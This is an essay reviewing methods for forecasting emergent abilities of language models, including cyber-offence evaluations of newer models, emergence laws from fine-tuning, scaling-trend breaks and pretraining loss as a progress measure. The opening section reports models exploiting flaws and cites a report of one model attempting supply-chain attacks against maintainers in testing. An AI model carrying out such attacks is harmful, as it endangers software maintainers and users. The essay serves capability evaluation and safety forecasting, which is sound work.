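The two generations were much closer on shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% success on separate network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. Such differences compound over a long attack. With an 85% chance of success at each step and no retries, a model would complete ten steps only 20% of the time. This could explain part of Sol's failure, but a model with a 20% chance would still succeed occasionally, and the Astra models'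 experiments suggest that they were also working differently.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. AISI thinks its result supports the rating. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was unable to successfully attack fully hardened targets, so whether it qualifies depends partly on how strong a target's defences must be to count as hardened.

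### What a fair comparison of generations would require

As with other benchmarks, the flaws should be newer than the models' training data, so the published Mythos examples no longer qualify for models trained after April. It is hard to judge from existing scores how much this matters for exploits. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench. The model scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from the previous three months' flaws. Memorization of the older flaws might explain the difference, but the recent flaws might also be harder.

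Each model should then get the same material at every level of help: the whole project, the right file, and the right function without hints. This would show whether an older model fails to recognise a flaw or only fails to look in the right place. The test should include repaired copies and ordinary sound code, and graders shouldn't know which model wrote each report. Models could be scored by the share of faulty functions they flag minus the share of repaired ones they flag. In Fort's runs, GPT-OSS-120b would score 100 points and the models that warned every time would score zero, although all of them flagged the faulty code every time.

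All the models should search the same old version of a program, so that the order of testing gives none of them an advantage. They should also have equal budgets, and the comparison should be repeated at several budget levels. A cheap model may need ten runs to find what an expensive one finds in one, and a defender with a fixed budget would not care about the difference. For exploits, evaluators should record intermediate stages as well as complete success, and switch off safeguards for every model, since a refusal would otherwise count as a lack of skill.

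A shared harness keeps the conditions equal, but testers should also run the older model with the best harness available for it, as Vidoc did with Opus 4.6. They should name the exact checkpoint and include a cheap model from the newer generation and an expensive one from the older. Few people can run such a test while a model is restricted. The firms that retested the Mythos examples in April could not run Mythos itself, so organisations with early access, such as AISI, and the developers have to do that work.

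## Can a new ability be predicted from models that lack it?

The most direct way to test whether an ability appears without warning is to try to predict it from weaker models. If researchers can predict roughly where it will appear, those models must show some sign of it, even if they all score no better than guessing. A failed prediction is weaker evidence, because a better method might have worked.

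When every model tested so far scores at chance, the scores look the same whether the ability will appear in the next model or never. Forecasting is much easier once scores have started to rise, as they had when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results. Hu and colleagues used repeated sampling, which can reveal very low success rates, but not on multiple-choice tests.

### Fine-tuning the models that fail

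Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got more information out of weak models by training them on the task. A fine-tuned model beats chance at an earlier stage of pretraining than a model that sees only a few solved examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold earlier still, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found. Snell and colleagues measured how far the threshold moves with the amount of data, then extrapolated back to almost none. Like Du and colleagues, they placed the threshold at a level of pretraining loss:

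- accuracy = B + A × max(0, E − loss)
- E = k × (log D)^α + C

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss below which accuracy starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants the researchers fit to the results. They call the second formula an emergence law. They forecast the threshold without fine-tuning by setting D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

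Suppose that α is 1 and that models beat chance once their loss falls below 2.10 with 6,400 examples, 2.04 with 800 and 1.98 with 100. Each eightfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.06, so the threshold should be 1.92 with about 12 examples. A researcher could make this forecast before any model had reached a loss of 1.92.

The researchers tested the method on copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved during training. On four benchmarks, the smallest model stayed at or near chance throughout its training, while the larger two rose above chance. The researchers fitted the law to the smallest model alone and used the larger two to locate the true threshold. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of that threshold, which was the researchers' criterion for success. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and lowering the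 loss by 0.1 nats raises the probability of the right token by about 10% on average.

The researchers then withheld the later copies of the smallest model to see how early they could have made each forecast. The last column of the table compares the strongest model they needed for a successful forecast with the first model that beat chance.

| Benchmark | Subject | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|
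| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 1.9 |

Forecasts from even weaker models failed, some by a wide margin. The GSM8K figure is slightly generous, because one forecast narrowly missed despite using stronger models than the earliest successful forecast. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, which may make the version they chose look more accurate than it is.

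The results are good evidence that these four thresholds came with some warning. But the warning is short, since a developer may well use more than four times as much compute for its next generation of models.

On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear when the loss was about 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would take 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large. The 0.1-nat criterion can also be lenient. By this estimate, 0.15 nats corresponds to more than four times as many parameters, so a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two in model size and still count as a success.

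One of their experiments resembles a comparison between generations. OpenLLaMA V2 differs from V1 only in its training text, so the researchers measured the loss of both versions on the same held-out web pages. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that V2 would cross the MMLU threshold before V1.

Snell and colleagues warn that their law may not hold for models with a different architecture or models trained to imitate other models. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out something the model has already learned, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would have produced. They also expect fine-tuning to help less on agentic tasks, which combine many skills.

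### Many model families on one scale

Fine-tuning requires access to the weak models' parameters and a supply of practice material. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses the benchmark scores of about 100 published models. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few capability axes describe most of the differences between models. Within a family, a model's position on these axes rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ mainly in how much capability they get from the same compute.

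To forecast performance on another task, the researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. With a single axis it is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × capability))

If each new model increases a + b × capability by 2, the success rate goes from 1% to 7%, then 36%, then 80%, all on the same curve.

Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and found that the curves predicted stronger models' results on several supposedly emergent tasks. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks. They did the same for two prompting methods: chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, and self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. Fitting one curve with the method and another without it forecasts how the method's effect will change as models get stronger. A method that seems to work only with newer models may follow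 a trend already visible in the older ones.

If all the weaker models are on the flat part of the S, many different curves fit them equally well, so the forecast could be almost anything. Fine-tuning then provides information that the scores alone can't. Training on the test task also distorts forecasts. A model family trained for the standard benchmarks will look more capable than it is, so the forecast for a different task will be too high.

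In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found a close linear relationship between pretraining loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores were noisy, jumped, or got worse as the models improved. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

Some of the 61% may still be predictable, because a task with a threshold does not follow a straight line even if someone could have forecast the threshold. But the figure makes success on a few selected tasks weak evidence that the same method will work on the next one. A better test would be a set of forecasts published before the newer models existed, including those that failed.

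### The order in which skills appear

Researchers may be able to predict which skills will come before a new one, even if nobody can predict when it will appear. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked performance on 91 small tasks during the training of ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks had a single step, such as turning "run" into "running", while others combined steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

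They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task and compared the order of tasks between models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last.

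The agreement depends on how Liu and colleagues defined the threshold. The correlations dropped substantially when they recorded the point at which a model reached a certain share of its own best score instead of a fixed score. They argue that a relative threshold means little for a weak model. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 10% reaches nine tenths of its best at 9%. This objection is fair, but the fixed threshold may exaggerate the agreement. They grouped all the tasks a model never learned at the end of its order, so any two models automatically agree that the tasks neither of them learned come last.

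Combined tasks appeared no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. The scoring rule partly explains this order. A model that gets each of two independent steps right 85% of the time gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on the parts but not on the combination.

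The researchers could also reconstruct how a model's accuracy on a combined task had changed during training, without having tested it on that task at the time. They compared the model's internal activity on the combined task with its activity on other tasks, and predicted that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. The average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. However, they measured the activity only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the method can't forecast an ability that the model still lacks.

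### When a new generation breaks the trend

For commercial models, forecasters usually extend a line through past results. Whether a new generation is ahead of the trend depends on which measure and which line they choose. Few benchmarks are useful for many years, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Researchers therefore combine several benchmarks into an index.

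Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to do this for mathematics with a formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one 2 units above it succeeds 88% of the time. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so two models' scores are comparable even if the models didn't answer all the same questions. Epoch AI then rescaled the results to put Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as in its broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

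To decide whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI tried eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, and repeated this for later dates. A more complicated curve will usually fit past data better without necessarily improving predictions of new data.

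The ECI, the mathematics index and METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that agents can complete all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without tools. Developers have probably trained models less for this, but WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

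A leave-one-out check repeats an analysis with each observation removed in turn, to see whether the result depends on any one of them. In Epoch AI's check, several accelerating curves could fit best, depending on which model was removed. The evidence therefore supports a speed-up but not a precise growth rate.

A break in the best score can also reflect a change in which company is ahead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI results by developer. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A test should therefore compare a new model with its own developer's trend as well as with the best models from all companies.

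AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies a leave-one-out check to the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time within a small limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so a model could be far ahead of the first forecast but behind the second.

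The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend didn't depend on any single model. This check can't detect errors that affect every model, such as a poor estimate of how long the tasks take people. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the test was too easy to show by how much. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Settling that would require later models and longer tasks, because leaving out one of the two unusual models would not have been enough.

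Even a clear change in doubling time may come from the task-length scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steadily improving models would seem to speed up in the easy range and slow down after it. AISI's hacking tasks may not have the same easy range, but if they do, the 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls within it.

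### Can pretraining loss forecast abilities?

If abilities appear at particular losses, a record of how loss falls over time could help date when they appear. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published such a record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures contain the same information. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software.

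In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates that the rate of decline increased by a factor of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The table compares this break with the two that Epoch AI found in measures of capability.

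| Measure | Date of break | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | April 2024 | 1.9 times as fast |
| METR's software task length | October 2024 | 1.4 times as fast |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |

Progress on the capability measures sped up while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. If those are ECI scores, the gap is larger than the one between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5. A forecast of o3's abilities based on loss would have missed nearly all of this gain.

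The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell faster but, Techkoll reports, METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own index. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so either capability or loss can improve while the other stays the same.

Differences in tokenization may distort the measured change in loss. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If it uses fewer tokens for the same code, each token contains more information and is harder to predict, which could hide an improvement unless OpenAI corrected for it. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions this concern, along with Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests another explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied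 two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall was partly catching up, and extending it into 2027 would exaggerate future progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with the company's own loss record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes his finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability but hardly changed the loss. Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The companies measured loss on different texts, so we can't use their figures to tell whose models predict text better.

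In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open models is not reflected in their loss. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity before post-training, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or web pages. This finding may not hold for closed models, but it suggests that a forecast based only on loss would miss about half of the improvement.

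Loss is also too general a measure to identify an ability by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. Snell and colleagues did predict the loss at which abilities would appear, but only for four benchmarks and small models. A developer could try the same with its unreleased models, for example by fine-tuning them on hacking tasks and estimating the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

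The developer could then use the loss record to help estimate when models would reach that threshold. If the threshold were 0.15 nats below the current model's loss on the same code, new models would reach it in about seven years at OpenAI's earlier pace, but in about one year at the pace since February 2026. Better reinforcement learning could produce the ability sooner without lowering the loss, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate whenever it changed its post-training.
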